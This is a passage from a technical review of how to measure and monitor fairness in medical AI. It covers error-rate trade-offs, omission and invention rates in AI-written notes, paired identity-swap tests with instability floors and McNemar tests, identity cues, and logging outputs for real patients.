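In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) argue that the impossibility results matter little in practice, because hardly anyone needs exact equality. They found many combinations of error rates and predictive values that would keep two groups within five percentage points of each other on all three measures, even where the outcome rates differed by almost 20 points. In the example above, raising the positive predictive value from 50% to 70% would reduce the false-positive rates to 3.8% and 8.6%, which are less than five points apart.

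This objection is weaker in medicine than elsewhere. Bell and colleagues found fewer workable combinations at rates of 10% and 20% than at 40% and 50%, and many conditions that hospitals screen for are rarer than that. On real data, they used the known outcomes to search for a fair selection of people, which shows that such a selection exists but not that a model could find it in advance. Among 520 Bangladeshi patients, where 90% of the women and 45% of the men had the diabetes outcome, a fair selection existed only if the program picked between 5% and 10% of patients.

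### Differences and ratios

A gap can also look large or small depending on whether one reports it as a difference or a ratio. If one group's error rate is 2% and another's is 1%, the difference is only one percentage point, but the first group's rate is twice as high. Most work on fairness uses differences, although some, such as *No-Free-Fairness* (2026), uses ratios.

The best-known ratio is the four-fifths rule from US employment law, which treats a selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, 2026). The rule transfers poorly to medicine, where it is often unclear whether being selected is good. If being flagged counts as selection, the model in the example fails, because it flags 16% of group A and 32% of group B, a ratio of 0.5. If being left unflagged counts as selection,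 the same model passes, because the rates are 84% and 68%, a ratio of 0.81. Reporting both groups' rates, with the number of patients, avoids the problem.

### Counting errors in free text

A visit note has no single correct version, so Ŷ and Y don't exist for the note as a whole. A hospital can break the text into parts that a reviewer can check, or ask people to rate it. Both methods are useful, but their results can disagree, as the theme counts and the nurses' ratings did in the study of care plans for a heart patient.

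For omissions, a reviewer lists the facts that the note should contain and counts the missing ones:

omission rate = missing facts / facts that should appear

Whether omissions differ between groups can depend on whether they are counted per note or per fact. If one group's visits involve 20 relevant facts and another's involve 30, a model that drops 5% of facts will omit an average of 1 per note in the first group and 1.5 in the second. The groups then differ per note, even though the rate per fact is the same. Both results are correct, and the patients with longer visits do have more missing from their notes. An omitted holiday and omitted chest pain count equally in both measures unless the reviewer also grades how serious each omission is.

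For invented facts, the reviewer works in the other direction, from the note back to the source:

invention rate = unsupported statements / all statements in the note

A model can improve this rate by writing less, so the rate is best reported alongside omissions. It also depends on what reviewers treat as the source. In the staged visits with a Spanish interpreter, a reviewer who checked the notes against only the English half of the conversation would have judged notes that repeated the interpreter's mistakes to be faithful.

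The standard measure for speech recognition is the word error rate. A person transcribes the recording, and software counts the words that the program substituted (S), deleted (D) or inserted (I), relative to the number of words actually spoken (N):

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

If a program drops either "last" or "not" from the ten-word sentence "I have not had any chest pain since last Tuesday", the word error rate is 10%, but only the loss of "not" could change the patient's treatment. Counting errors in negations, drug names and doses separately would catch more of the errors that matter. The error rate is also reliable only if the human transcript is right, and a transcriber may struggle with the same accents as the program.

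Reading level is easy to compute for every draft. The Flesch–Kincaid formula estimates the US school grade that a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59

On the Flesch-Kincaid formula, a reply with 15 words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word scores at about grade 8. The formula doesn't measure meaning, so "take one PRN" scores as very easy, although many patients won't know that PRN means "as needed". It was also designed for English.

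A gap in reading level between patient groups is hard to interpret. Simpler replies may be what patients with little schooling need, or they may be simpler because the model left out information, such as a choice between two treatments. A hospital can tell which only by checking the same replies for omissions.

People can rate a reply's tone, such as how respectful or warm it is, on a scale of one to five, or a hospital can use a model judge, a second language model that scores the outputs of the first. Cheaper software counts positive and negative words, but this works badly in medicine because it counts "pain" and "cancer" as negative even though they express no attitude towards the patient. Average scores also hide rare insults. If one reply in 100 scores 1 instead of 4, the average falls by only 0.03.

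The usual way to measure stigmatising language is to have software count the share of notes in each group that contain at least one term from a list, such as "drug-seeking", "non-compliant" or "claims to be in pain". This method will miss a sentence like "says the pain is ten out of ten but is laughing with visitors", which casts doubt on the patient without using a listed term. If the list includes the single word "claims", the software will also flag harmless mentions of insurance claims.

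Counting stigmatising phrases in a model's output doesn't show where they came from. A hospital should therefore check each phrase against the source record to see whether the model repeated a clinician's language or added the phrase itself. The harm to the patient may be the same either way, but a change of model could certainly fix added phrases and might not fix repeated ones.

There is rarely a medical reason for one group to have more omissions, inventions or recognition errors than another, so a gap of zero is a sensible aim. Measuring these errors also avoids much of the conflict described above, which arises when a yes-or-no outcome is more common in one group. Elzayn and Goldin show that the impossibility need not apply to outcomes with more than two values. The main complication with text is that some visits are harder to record because they are longer, noisier or need an interpreter.

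### Fairness to an individual

All the measures so far compare groups. Counterfactual fairness concerns one patient at a time. A decision is fair in this sense if it would have been the same had the patient belonged to a different group:

Ŷ(A) = Ŷ(B) for the same patient

Here Ŷ(A) is the decision the model would make if the patient belonged to group A. Nobody can observe this decision for the same patient as a member of two different groups. A strict comparison would also include everything else that would have been different about the patient. For example, a woman with heart disease might have had an earlier diagnosis and a fuller record if she had been a man. A paired test, the method used in most of the one-time tests described earlier, is a simpler version that changes only the stated or implied identity. Its usual result is the flip rate, the share of cases in which the decision changes.

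A system can pass a paired test and still fail a group comparison. Matos and colleagues describe models that predict which glaucoma patients will need surgery within a year. One version didn't receive the patient's sex, so changing the sex could not have changed its answer. Yet the share of patients it flagged differed by 13.4 percentage points between the sexes, compared with 3.8 points for a version that did use sex. A difference in need could explain part of such a gap. Obermeyer and colleagues examined a cost-based program that also ignored race but gave Black patients the same score as white patients who were less ill, which a difference in need could not explain.

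A model can also satisfy demographic parity and still be biased against one group. Suppose a clinic's female patients are sicker than its male patients, and a model flags 20% of each. If the women's notes described them as men, the model would flag 26% of them. Demographic parity holds, but six in every 100 women lose a flag because of their sex, which a paired test would reveal.

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* cites a similar result in hiring from Sariola and colleagues. Rebalanced hiring data appeared to reach parity on the usual group measures, but a disparity of about ten percentage points remained when the researchers measured it with data from audit studies, in which employers receive matched applications from invented people of different groups.

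A hospital needs both kinds of measure, because a paired test detects when a model responds directly to a patient's identity but misses faults already in a group's records, such as interpreters' mistakes.

### How rarely researchers report these measures

Reviews suggest that few developers of medical models measure fairness. In *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Rountree, Lin and colleagues (2025) examined 45 prominent articles on models for cardiovascular disease and COVID-19 and found that none evaluated a fairness measure. *The ethics of data mining in healthcare* describes a set of 20 studies, fewer than a quarter of which reported one.

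Research on language models has a similar weakness. *Large Language Models for Mental Health Prediction* (Bleuze, Fort and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 201 studies published from 2019 to 2024, most of them on detecting depression. Of these, 164 mentioned bias or clinical usefulness, though they did not necessarily measure either. Only 31 raised any issue that arises after a system goes into use.

Matos and colleagues found 63 fairness measures in 42 publications, but having more measures to choose from would not help much. Only 19 had been proposed specifically for health care, and only one assessed whether a model's decisions benefit patients. The measures rarely came with confidence intervals, although the groups they compare are often small. Many had hardly been tested in medicine, and Matos and colleagues advise against using those for now.

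Matos and colleagues advise against some popular measures, including the gap in overall accuracy, which Davis and colleagues tracked in the surgical models. Their objection is that overall accuracy gives a missed pneumonia and a false alarm equal weight. They do recommend comparing the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen ill patient has a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, as long as calibration is also checked. Their review covers prediction models, so it does not evaluate measures for notes or messages.

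### Choosing by clinical consequence

If the measures conflict and most are poorly tested, one way to choose is to consider how each type of error affects patients. Sensitivity should come first when a missed case could be fatal and a false alarm leads to an extra blood test. False alarms deserve more weight when they lead to an unnecessary psychiatric referral or a risky biopsy.

Net benefit puts this reasoning into a number:

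net benefit = sensitivity × p − FPR × (1 − p) × w

The weight w is the harm of one false alarm relative to the benefit of one correct flag. Clinicians set w by deciding how likely a disease must be before they act. If a 20% chance is just enough to justify a test, w is 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25, so finding one ill patient is worth four unnecessary tests.

In the earlier example, the net benefit per 1,000 patients is 80 − 80 × 0.25 = 60 in group A and 160 − 160 × 0.25 = 120 in group B. If the hospital equalized the false-positive rates by flagging fewer people in group B, group B's net benefit would drop from 120 to about 53, and group A would gain nothing. On this reasoning, the hospital should accept the unequal false-positive rates and look for a more accurate model.

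Matos and colleagues consider net benefit by subgroup the most relevant threshold-based measure, though they want more testing. They cite a study of 477,558 people in the UK Biobank, a large health database. Adding ethnicity to a diabetes model increased the net benefit for Asian and Black participants, so a rule against using ethnicity would have made the model worse for both groups.

One objection is that the result depends on w. If the follow-up test were dangerous and clinicians wanted a 50% chance of disease before ordering it, w would be 1, and the same model would have zero net benefit in both groups. Patients may also weigh the harms differently from clinicians. For example, a group with bad experiences of psychiatry may consider an unnecessary referral far worse than the committee that chose w did. In the preprint of their review, *Critical Appraisal of Fairness Metrics in Clinical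 Predictive AI* (2025), Matos and colleagues call it unacceptable for a small, unrepresentative group to define fairness for everyone.

Net benefit is also hard to compare between groups. Group B's net benefit is twice group A's only because the disease is twice as common there; the benefit per ill patient is the same in both. A hospital that tried to equalise net benefit would neglect the group with more disease. The measure works better for comparing two models within one group.

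Some wrongs have no measurable clinical consequence. A note that describes a patient with contempt is wrong even if the treatment is perfect, and so is a worse answer given because of the patient's race, even if a nurse corrects it. Choosing fairness measures based only on clinical consequences would miss both. It would also be hard to do for free text, since nobody has good figures on how often a missing symptom in a note leads to harm.

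Matos and colleagues suggest aiming for a minimum acceptable performance for every group, rather than equality. This avoids "levelling down", in which a hospital closes a gap by making the model worse for the group it had served well. However, a large gap can persist even when every group meets the minimum. They note that a group that benefits less at the start may also be the first to suffer when performance declines, so anyone who sets a minimum also needs to record the gap.

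There is still a stronger case for choosing fairness measures by the consequences of errors, as long as the hospital also treats demeaning language and direct responses to a patient's identity as faults in themselves. For triage, this means reporting sensitivity and false-positive rates separately. For notes, it means grading omissions and invented details by seriousness. For messages, it means checking whether the draft contains the urgent advice and whether the patient can read it.

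The hospital should settle these choices before release, because anyone who picks a measure after seeing the results can usually find one with no gap. It should also keep the numbers of correct flags, false alarms, misses and correctly unflagged patients for each group, so that anyone who disagrees with the choice can calculate the other yes-or-no measures later.

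## Repeating the same cases with only the patient's identity changed

Researchers usually run a paired test once, but a hospital that keeps the cases can repeat it for as long as it uses the model. Because the cases stay the same, a gap that first appears in a later run must come from the model, its settings or chance, rather than from a change in patients or their records.

### Running the test

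As a monitoring routine, the test has five steps:

1. Choose cases that cover every decision in the baseline, and keep their wording fixed.
2. Write versions of each case that differ only in the patient's identity.
3. Before release, run every version several times through the hospital's own system, with the settings that clinicians will use.
4. For each decision, record how often the model recommends it for each group. The differences are the baseline gaps.
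5. Run the same cases again on a schedule and after every known change, and compare the new gaps with the baseline.

Some of the cases should be ambiguous, because gaps are most likely to appear in such cases. McCalla and colleagues found this in psychiatric diagnosis, and it also holds outside medicine. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, had 11 models assign priorities to invented emergency calls. Cues to race, gender or religion changed the priority mainly when it was unclear how serious the incident was.

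Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, recommend running the versions in random order and recording the time of each run. If the hospital ran all the versions with white patients in the morning and all those with Black patients in the afternoon, a change at the model provider around noon would look like racial bias.

The prompts also have to be exactly the same from one run to the next. Facchini saved every prompt to a file and confirmed a year later that the new file matched the old one byte for byte. In a pilot by Bellibatlu and colleagues, the model declined one request about the reference patient, so the team sent it again with an explanation that the case was invented. The other patients' prompts had no such explanation, so the prompts no longer differed only in identity, and two apparent signs of bias in prescribing had to be thrown out.

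Monitoring has to test the whole deployed system, because the software around a model can change its answers. Young and Matthews tested two copies of Gemma 3 12B, one compressed to four bits on their own computer and one at 16 bits from an online provider. The online copy recommended the high opioid dose about 25 percentage points more often. The serving software and prompt format also differed, so compression may not be the cause, but the doses one copy recommends are a poor guide to what the other will recommend. The two copies did not detectably differ in the gaps between patients.

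### Comparing a new run with the baseline

To detect fairness drift, the hospital should test the change in the gap rather than compare whether the gap was statistically significant at each time. Suppose the gap was four percentage points at release and six a year later, each with a standard error (the typical size of chance variation) of 2.5 points. Only the later gap is statistically significant, so it looks new. But the change is two points, with a standard error of about 3.5 if the two errors are independent, and chance could easily produce a change of that size.

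The hospital should also keep the sign of each gap, which shows which group is worse off. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (Ceross and Zhu, 2026) examines comparisons that use only the size of the gap. In one of its examples, the old model flags 50% of ill patients in both groups, and the updated model flags 50% in one group and 55% in the other. The true gap has grown from zero to five points. With 2,000 ill patients in one group and 500 in the other, chance alone gives the old model a measured gap that averages about two points when the sign is ignored. The measured increase therefore averages about three points instead of five. Averaging ten such periods makes the estimate more precise but does not correct this two-point error.

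### When to repeat the test

*Risk-based test framework* and similar proposals tie new tests to known changes. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning a fixed set of cases, including bias tests, when any of these change:

- the provider or model version
- the prompt templates or the ranking of retrieved documents
- a large part of the document collection

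Facchini also argues for auditing a model whenever it changes instead of at fixed intervals, because a provider can replace it at any time. However, providers seldom announce version drift, so a hospital also needs regular audits to catch changes it doesn't know about.

No study establishes how often to repeat these tests. New York City accepts a bias audit of hiring software for up to a year. That looks too long for a rented language model, since Facchini found that one model's preference for elite graduates had grown within five weeks. Monthly testing seems a sensible starting point, though a hospital that runs an unchanged open model on its own computers could test less often.

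Computing cost is unlikely to be the obstacle for short answers. Young and Matthews paid online providers $14.68 for 37,440 short answers. At that average price, running 300 cases with eight identities five times each, for 12,000 answers, would cost about $5. Long records and multi-step systems cost more, and someone has to write the cases and read the results. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that the hospitals serving the most patients with limited English or public insurance are often the least able to pay for repeated testing.

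When the hospital controls the date of an update, it can test before switching. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti (2026) proposes release checkpoints that block an update until it passes targeted tests, but he lists setting reliable pass marks for systems whose answers vary as an unsolved problem. If the provider is retiring a model, the hospital can use the notice period to run the old and new versions side by side. Running both on the same day separates the effect of the replacement from any earlier drift.

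A simple extra measure is the share of cases in which the old and new versions make different decisions. *RADE* (2026) recommends using it to find cases that need inspection, and notes that a change may be an improvement. It doesn't measure fairness, because many decisions can change while the gaps between groups stay the same, for example if the new version orders more scans for every group.

### How often a model disagrees with itself

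A model's answers vary by chance, so part of a paired test's flip rate is unrelated to the patient's identity. The instability floor measures this chance variation as the share of repeated runs of an identical prompt in which the decision changes.

Bellibatlu and colleagues measured this floor in an agent, a language model that works through a case in several steps. The agent judged urgency, ordered tests, received fixed results, decided whether to admit the patient, and wrote prescriptions and documentation. The team ran each of 16 invented cases ten times unchanged, then compared every pair of runs of the same case on six yes-or-no decisions. With 45 pairs per case, this gave 4,320 comparisons.

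The decision differed in 374 comparisons, or 8.7% (95% confidence interval 5.6% to 11.7%). The rate was 2.2% for intensive care, 14.2% for admission and 17.9% for advising caution with a controlled drug. The prompt gave no criteria for the decision about caution, so its high rate may partly reflect a vague question.

All ten runs gave the same answer in 75 of the 96 combinations of case and decision, so the instability came from the other 21. If a model answers yes in five of ten runs, 25 of the 45 pairs of runs (56%) have different answers.

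Across six models, the average floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. The two smallest models of known size were at opposite ends of that range, so a model's size did not predict its floor. The main model's floor was 8.7%, but an earlier run with only four cases had estimated it at 13.6%. A hospital therefore has to measure the floor on its own system, using a reasonable number of cases and measuring each decision separately.

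When Deb Purkayastha and colleagues added race and sex to exam questions, 20.3% of the answers changed. That figure is within the range of floors for the six models, but the tasks were too different to subtract any of those floors from it.

A model's average can stay stable across repeated runs while many of its individual decisions change. For example, it could call half the patients urgent in every run but choose a different half each time. In their large emergency study, Omar and colleagues repeated 100 cases five times and found no significant difference between the repetitions, but this result does not rule out such changes.

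### What temperature zero and voting remove

Setting the temperature to zero removed much of the instability. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran four models on their own computer, and at this setting three of them gave the same decisions in all five runs. The fourth model's floor fell by 89%, to 2.7%. A model served by an online provider still gave different decisions for the same input in 2.3% of comparisons, which is consistent with the rounding effects described at the start.

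Majority voting means asking the model the same question several times and keeping the most common answer. With five answers per vote, the main model's floor fell from 8.7% to 5.3%, a 39% reduction (95% confidence interval 18% to 64%). Voting helps little when the model's answers are almost evenly split, because the majority can easily go either way.

A hospital should not use either method in the test unless its real system uses it too. Suppose that at the clinic's normal temperature, a model recommends a scan with a probability of 49% for one group and 51% for the other. At temperature zero, a model choosing between two single-word answers would never recommend a scan for the first group and always recommend one for the second. If the probabilities were 60% and 90%, it would recommend a scan for everyone at temperature zero, and the test would find no gap even though the clinic's patients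 would face a gap of 30 points.

### Why a real effect barely changes the flip rate

Bellibatlu and colleagues use algebra to show why the flip rate isn't a good test for bias, even when the floor is measured correctly.

Let p be the probability that a model recommends a treatment when a given case describes a patient from group A, and q the probability when it describes a patient from group B. Each run is independent. Two runs for group A disagree if one says yes and the other no, which can happen in two orders:

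floor for A = 2p(1 − p)

floor for B = 2q(1 − q)

A flip occurs if the model says yes for A and no for B, or the reverse:

flip rate = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = p + q − 2pq

The average of the two floors is p + q − p² − q². Subtracting it from the flip rate leaves p² + q² − 2pq, which is (p − q)². So:

expected flip rate = average floor + (p − q)²

If identity has no effect, p equals q and the expected flip rate equals the floor. An effect raises the flip rate only by the square of its size, so a small effect barely changes it.

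If a model recommends a treatment with probability p = 0.5 for one version of the patient and q = 0.6 for the other, two runs of the same version will disagree 50% of the time for the first and 48% for the second. These floors average 49%, and the flip rate between the two versions is 50%. A gap that would deprive one patient in ten of the treatment therefore raises the flip rate only one percentage point above that average.

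Measuring the floor in only one group is also risky. If p is 0.7 and q is 0.8, the flip rate is 38%, which is below group A's floor of 42% even though the groups differ by ten percentage points. A hospital that measured the floor only for its reference patients could mistake this for unusually fair treatment.

### Counting which way the decisions flip

The direction of the flips contains the information that the flip rate throws away. With p = 0.5 and q = 0.6, the expected results for 1,000 cases, with one run per group, are:

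| | Recommended for B | Not recommended for B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended for A | 300 | 200 |
| Not recommended for A | 300 | 200 |

In 300 of the 500 flips, only the group B patient gets the treatment, and in the other 200, only the group A patient does. McNemar's test ignores the cases where the decisions agree and compares the split among the flips with what coin tosses would produce. Tossing a coin 500 times gives 250 heads on average, with a standard deviation of about 11. A result of 300 is 4.5 standard deviations above that average, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about once in 100,000 tests.

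The difference in the number of cases needed is enormous. Young and Matthews use a standard formula for the smallest average difference that a test has an 80% chance of detecting:

smallest detectable difference = 2.8 × s / √n

Here s is the standard deviation of the paired differences and n is the number of cases. In the example, s is 0.7 for the signed difference, so about 400 cases are enough to detect the ten-point gap. To detect the one-point rise in the flip rate, a hospital would need nearly 20,000 cases, even if it knew the floor exactly.

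Fewer cases are enough when most decisions are stable. Bellibatlu and colleagues simulated a ten-point shift using the probabilities they observed in their main model. McNemar's test detected the shift in 15% of simulations with 50 cases, 44% with 100 and 94% with 300. Their pilot had four cases, too few to produce a significant result whatever the model did.

The test can miss bias that runs in opposite directions in different cases. If identity raises the probability by ten percentage points in half the cases and lowers it by ten in the other half, the flips cancel out. With 300 cases, the simulated test detected this only 5% of the time. For example, a model might recommend admission less often for women than for men with chest pain but more often for women with abdominal pain, and a test that combined the two complaints would miss both differences. The hospital can reduce this risk by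 deciding in advance which kinds of case to analyse separately. To detect an effect in a single case, it has to run that case many times for each identity.

Running the same case more times does not replace testing more cases. If ten runs of one case all favour the same group, they may reflect a quirk of that case. When the hospital runs each version of a case several times, it should average the results for each version before testing the differences between versions. The same approach works for text, where the versions might differ in reading level or the number of omitted facts.

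### Labels, names and other signs of identity

Whoever writes the cases must decide how to indicate the patient's identity. A label such as "a Black woman" is clear and easy to change, but it is rare in real notes, and models may respond to it more carefully than usual. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), which tested decisions about people, most models favoured the groups less on balance when the prompt used names instead of labels.

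*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison of ways to signal a user's identity. The researchers sent three models 14.8 million requests for advice about health, salaries or the law. The health requests described symptoms and asked whether to seek care. To indicate that the user was Black or white, the researchers used a label, a first name or an earlier conversation by a real user from that group. They also translated requests into African American English and compared them with the standard English originals.

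The way a request signalled the user's identity affected the answer more than which identity it signalled. The researchers measured how much each answer changed from the answer to the same request with no identity given. The pattern of changes was almost identical for Black and white users when the kind of cue was the same (a correlation of 0.98). When the group was the same but the kind of cue differed, the correlation was only 0.66.

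The direction of the gap could also change. In eight of nine combinations of model and task, at least two cues produced clearly opposite results about which race did better. The researchers used the direction found with most cues as the reference. A test with a single cue would have contradicted that reference 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% of the time for gender.

One reason is that models often don't recognise the group. GPT-5.2 identified Black users 99% of the time from a label, but only 10% from dialect and less than 2% from earlier conversations. Another reason is that cues carry other information, such as sentence length or topic. OLMo 2 never identified dialect speakers as Black, yet dialect changed its answers more than it changed those of the other two models. Worse advice would affect a patient who writes in that dialect just as much even if the model hadn't inferred their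 race.

Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several realistic cues and reporting the results for each separately. A hospital could use names, dialect in patients' messages, and any information in its records about insurance and the need for an interpreter. Guey and colleagues found larger gender gaps when cases were in Mandarin and larger racial gaps when they were in English, so a clinic that works in two languages needs cases in both.

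### Several names and a few controls

A single name can create a false finding. In the pain study, one model seemed to rate other patients' pain slightly higher than white men's. Young and Matthews had used two white men's names, so they could check each separately. The other patients' ratings averaged 0.133 points higher than Greg Baker's but only 0.010 points higher than Todd Walsh's. If the study had used only Greg Baker's name, the result would have looked like a small bias against white men, but the model may have been reacting to that one name.

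Control versions help show whether a decision changed because of the patient's identity or for another reason, such as the wording. Bellibatlu and colleagues included an identical copy of each case, a version that gave the patient's eye colour, and one with an invented nationality, which checks whether the model reacts to any unusual word. In their small pilot, decisions for a Black woman on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, differed from those for the reference patient in 6 of 24 comparisons. Decisions for the identical copy differed in 5, so the result for the Black woman is weak evidence of bias.

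A hospital can also check that its test would detect bias by adding a known amount and trying to measure it. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) did this in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* by adding artificial gaps to models' rankings of triage patients. They measured an added gap of 0.50 places as 0.48. They measured a gap of 0.10 as 0.08, but that estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero. Without added gaps, their test found no significant differences between names in hiring, lending or triage.

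If clinicians give the model one case at a time, the test should do the same. Vohra and Ravikiran also showed models four identical applications together, with names from different races. The models ranked all four equally every time, and usually recognised a fairness test when asked the purpose of the request. They also ranked the applications equally when only a hobby differed, so the ties may just be due to the identical content. If the real system ranks patients, the hospital should vary their order, because being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, at least as much as any effect of race in that test.

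### Pairing on the random seed

The decoder's random choices come from a sequence of numbers that depends on a starting value, called the seed. Some systems let the user set the seed. Using the same seed for both versions of a case can remove some of the chance variation between them, which makes them easier to compare.

Young and Matthews found that using the same seed substantially reduced flips in most configurations without reasoning. It made no difference in 11 of the 22 configurations that accepted a seed, including every configuration with reasoning turned on or set to high effort. Some providers don't accept a seed.

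The comparison with the floor can also be unfair if the two sets of runs use seeds differently. When Gemma 3 was given the same prompt repeatedly with different seeds, its strong-opioid decision changed in 17.9% of runs, which is the floor. When the patient's identity changed but the seed didn't, the flip rate was only 5.7%, as though changing the patient made the model more consistent. When the seed changed too, the flip rate was 19.3%, close to the floor. The formula above also assumes independent runs, so it doesn't apply to runs that share a seed.

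### Many comparisons, and showing that a gap is small

Comparing seven identities with a reference patient on six decisions makes 42 comparisons, so the p-values need correcting. The Holm correction limits the risk of any false finding. For seven comparisons, it requires the smallest p-value to be at most 0.05/7, the next at most 0.05/6, and so on, and stops at the first failure. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false findings among those that pass. It suits a hospital that would rather investigate a few false findings than miss a real gap.

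The analysis also has to be repeatable. Young and Matthews calculated p-values by random shuffling, and one corrected p-value went from 0.064 to 0.044 between interim analyses although its data had not changed. They then fixed the random numbers for each comparison and used many more shuffles. Without such precautions, a monthly report could show a new gap even though the model had given the same answers.

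A hospital can use an equivalence test to rule out a meaningful gap, as in the pain study. It chooses a margin, the largest gap it would accept, and concludes that the gap is smaller only if the whole 90% confidence interval lies within that margin. With a margin of five points, an interval from −2 to +4 passes and one from −3 to +6 does not. For triage ratings, Vohra and Ravikiran could rule out a racial gap as large as the one found in an earlier study. They could not do so for triage rankings, so the lack of a significant difference there is weak evidence of fairness.

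### When identity is medically relevant

A paired test counts every systematic difference as possible bias, so it works badly for cases where the patient's identity should affect care. One remedy is to leave such cases out, as Tonneau and colleagues did. But a hospital that dropped every case involving pregnancy or an interpreter would no longer be checking the model for bias against some of the patients who most need protection.

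Bellibatlu and colleagues instead list in advance which differences are defensible, and in which direction. A patient with limited English may reasonably get an earlier follow-up appointment or more referrals, so they don't count those differences as bias, but they would count a later appointment. They count any difference by insurance in pain relief or urgency, and any difference between groups in stigmatising language. They also count any difference by age, because both too little urgency and too much intensive care can harm older patients.

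Writing the list before the test prevents anyone from inventing a medical reason for an embarrassing result. But the entries are the researchers' judgments, and no panel of clinicians has approved them. A hospital would need its own clinicians to review the list and update it when guidelines change.

### What fixed cases miss

Fixed cases become less like current care as new drugs arrive, guidelines change, or the clinic starts seeing patients with conditions the cases don't cover. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that fixed sets can detect the return of known failures and recommends adding clinicians' reviews of fresh cases. *RADE* similarly recommends testing each update on both a permanent set and a new one.

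If the hospital replaces all the cases at once, it can't tell whether a change in the gap from the baseline comes from the model or the new cases. It can avoid this by running the old and new sets on the same day at least once. If the gap that day is three points on the old cases and seven on the new ones, the four-point difference comes from the cases or chance, not from a change in the model.

The cases may also enter a model's training data, especially if they are public. Young and Matthews point out that this exposure would be the same for every identity in their test, since they added the identities themselves. That helps, but a model that has memorised the right answer to a case may give it whoever the patient is, and still treat patients differently by identity in unfamiliar cases. Bellibatlu and colleagues plan to keep some cases secret, generate others from templates and mark all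 of them with a distinctive string that makes copies easier to find. A hospital that sends its cases to an outside provider should check whether the contract lets the provider train on them.

Typed cases also miss bias that comes from speech recognition, interpreters or earlier notes. A hospital can test for some of this bias by playing recorded visits to its AI scribe, as Rabotin and colleagues did. The comparison is less exact, though, because two speakers never differ only in accent.

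A paired test also can't detect a model that treats every version of a patient equally badly. If the model gives too little pain relief for sickle cell disease, the white and Black versions of the case will both get too little. The test will show no gap, even though most of the patients undertreated in the clinic will be Black.

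## Measuring the outputs written for real patients

Live monitoring measures a system's outputs for real patients and compares them between groups. It can detect faults that a paired test misses, because it covers real visits and records. But real patients differ in much more than their identity, so a gap between groups can have many explanations, and a hospital needs good records to tell them apart.

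### What to record for each output

For each output, a hospital should keep the model version, the instructions, the input, the draft, the clinician's edits and the final text. Without the model version, it can't tell whether a new gap came from a change of model or a change in patients. If it keeps only final notes, it can't tell whether the model or the clinician wrote a stigmatising phrase.

Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025), in *A global log for medical AI*, propose a standard format called MedLog. It is a medical counterpart to syslog, which computer systems use to record events. Each MedLog record covers one run of a model and has nine fields:

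| Field | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Header | Time, server and an identifier for the event |
| Model | Model version and any databases it searched |
| User | The person or program that called the model |
| Target | Usually the patient's identifier |
| Inputs | Instructions, prompt and patient data |
| Internal artifacts (optional) | Retrieved passages, reasoning, confidence estimates |
| Outputs | The text or score that people see |
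| Outcomes | What clinicians did and what happened to the patient |
| Feedback | Users' ratings and comments |

The system writes the record in stages, storing what is known in a first message when the model starts, then adding the output, the outcome and any feedback in later messages with the same identifier. A record therefore exists even if the model fails, and a hospital can add an outcome weeks later. Outcomes can include what clinicians did in the patient's record after seeing the output, so their edits fit there, although edits have no separate field.

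Logs like this grow quickly. In New York, one model that predicts missed appointments generated 2.9 million records in eight months. Noori and colleagues therefore let hospitals keep full detail for only a sample of outputs. Sampling small groups more heavily makes bias in them easier to find, because a simple random sample of 5% would include only about ten outputs a month from a group with 200. The analysis then has to account for the unequal sampling rates.

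A hospital can also store pointers to patient data instead of copies, which exposes less private information. Bern University Hospital did this in its MedLog pilot. But the hospital can recover the original input from a pointer only if the database keeps old values. Otherwise, if someone later corrects a diagnosis, the pointer may lead to information the model never received.

Logging is easier when every request passes through one place. At Stanford Medicine, a single gateway handles and logs all requests to language models, according to Stanford HAI's *How to Build a Safe, Secure Medical AI Platform*. Stanford built the gateway for ChatEHR, which lets clinicians ask questions about a patient's record in a chat window.

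### Linking outputs to patients' groups

A MedLog record identifies the patient but has no field for race, language or insurance, so the hospital has to add these from its registration data. Some of the registration entries will be wrong, for example because a clerk guessed a patient's race instead of asking.

Such mistakes usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose an AI scribe omits an important symptom from 10% of notes for group A and 20% for group B. Of the patients whose record says A, 95% really belong to A, and of those whose record says B, 80% really belong to B. The measured rates are then 10.5% and 18%, a gap of 7.5 percentage points instead of 10. If the labelling mistakes are unrelated to the omissions, the general formula is:

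measured gap = true gap × (share of A labels that are right + share of B labels that are right − 1)

In this example, the measured gap is 0.75 times the true gap. If the registration desk corrected all its labels, the measured gap would rise from 7.5 points to 10. This would look like fairness drift, even though the notes had not become worse.

Missing entries can do more damage, because the patients who lack them may differ from everyone else. For example, staff may be less likely to record a preferred language for a patient who struggles to communicate at registration. A hospital that drops these patients from the analysis, or counts them as English speakers by default, could hide the people whose notes are most likely to be wrong. Reporting "unknown" as a separate group is better.

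When race is missing, analysts sometimes estimate it from a patient's surname and address, which is a form of imputation. One common method combines two probabilities:

P(group | surname, address) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(address | group)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose half the people with a patient's surname are Black and half are white. If a Black person is four times as likely as a white person to live in the patient's neighbourhood, the odds that the patient is Black are four to one, a probability of 80%. Labelling every such patient as Black would mislabel one in five.

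The method tends to mislabel Black patients who live in mostly white neighbourhoods, and these patients may have different insurance or attend different clinics from the Black patients it labels correctly. Because the errors are not random, the formula for the measured gap no longer applies, and the measured gap could be too large or too small. A surname and address are also a poor guide to whether someone needs an interpreter.

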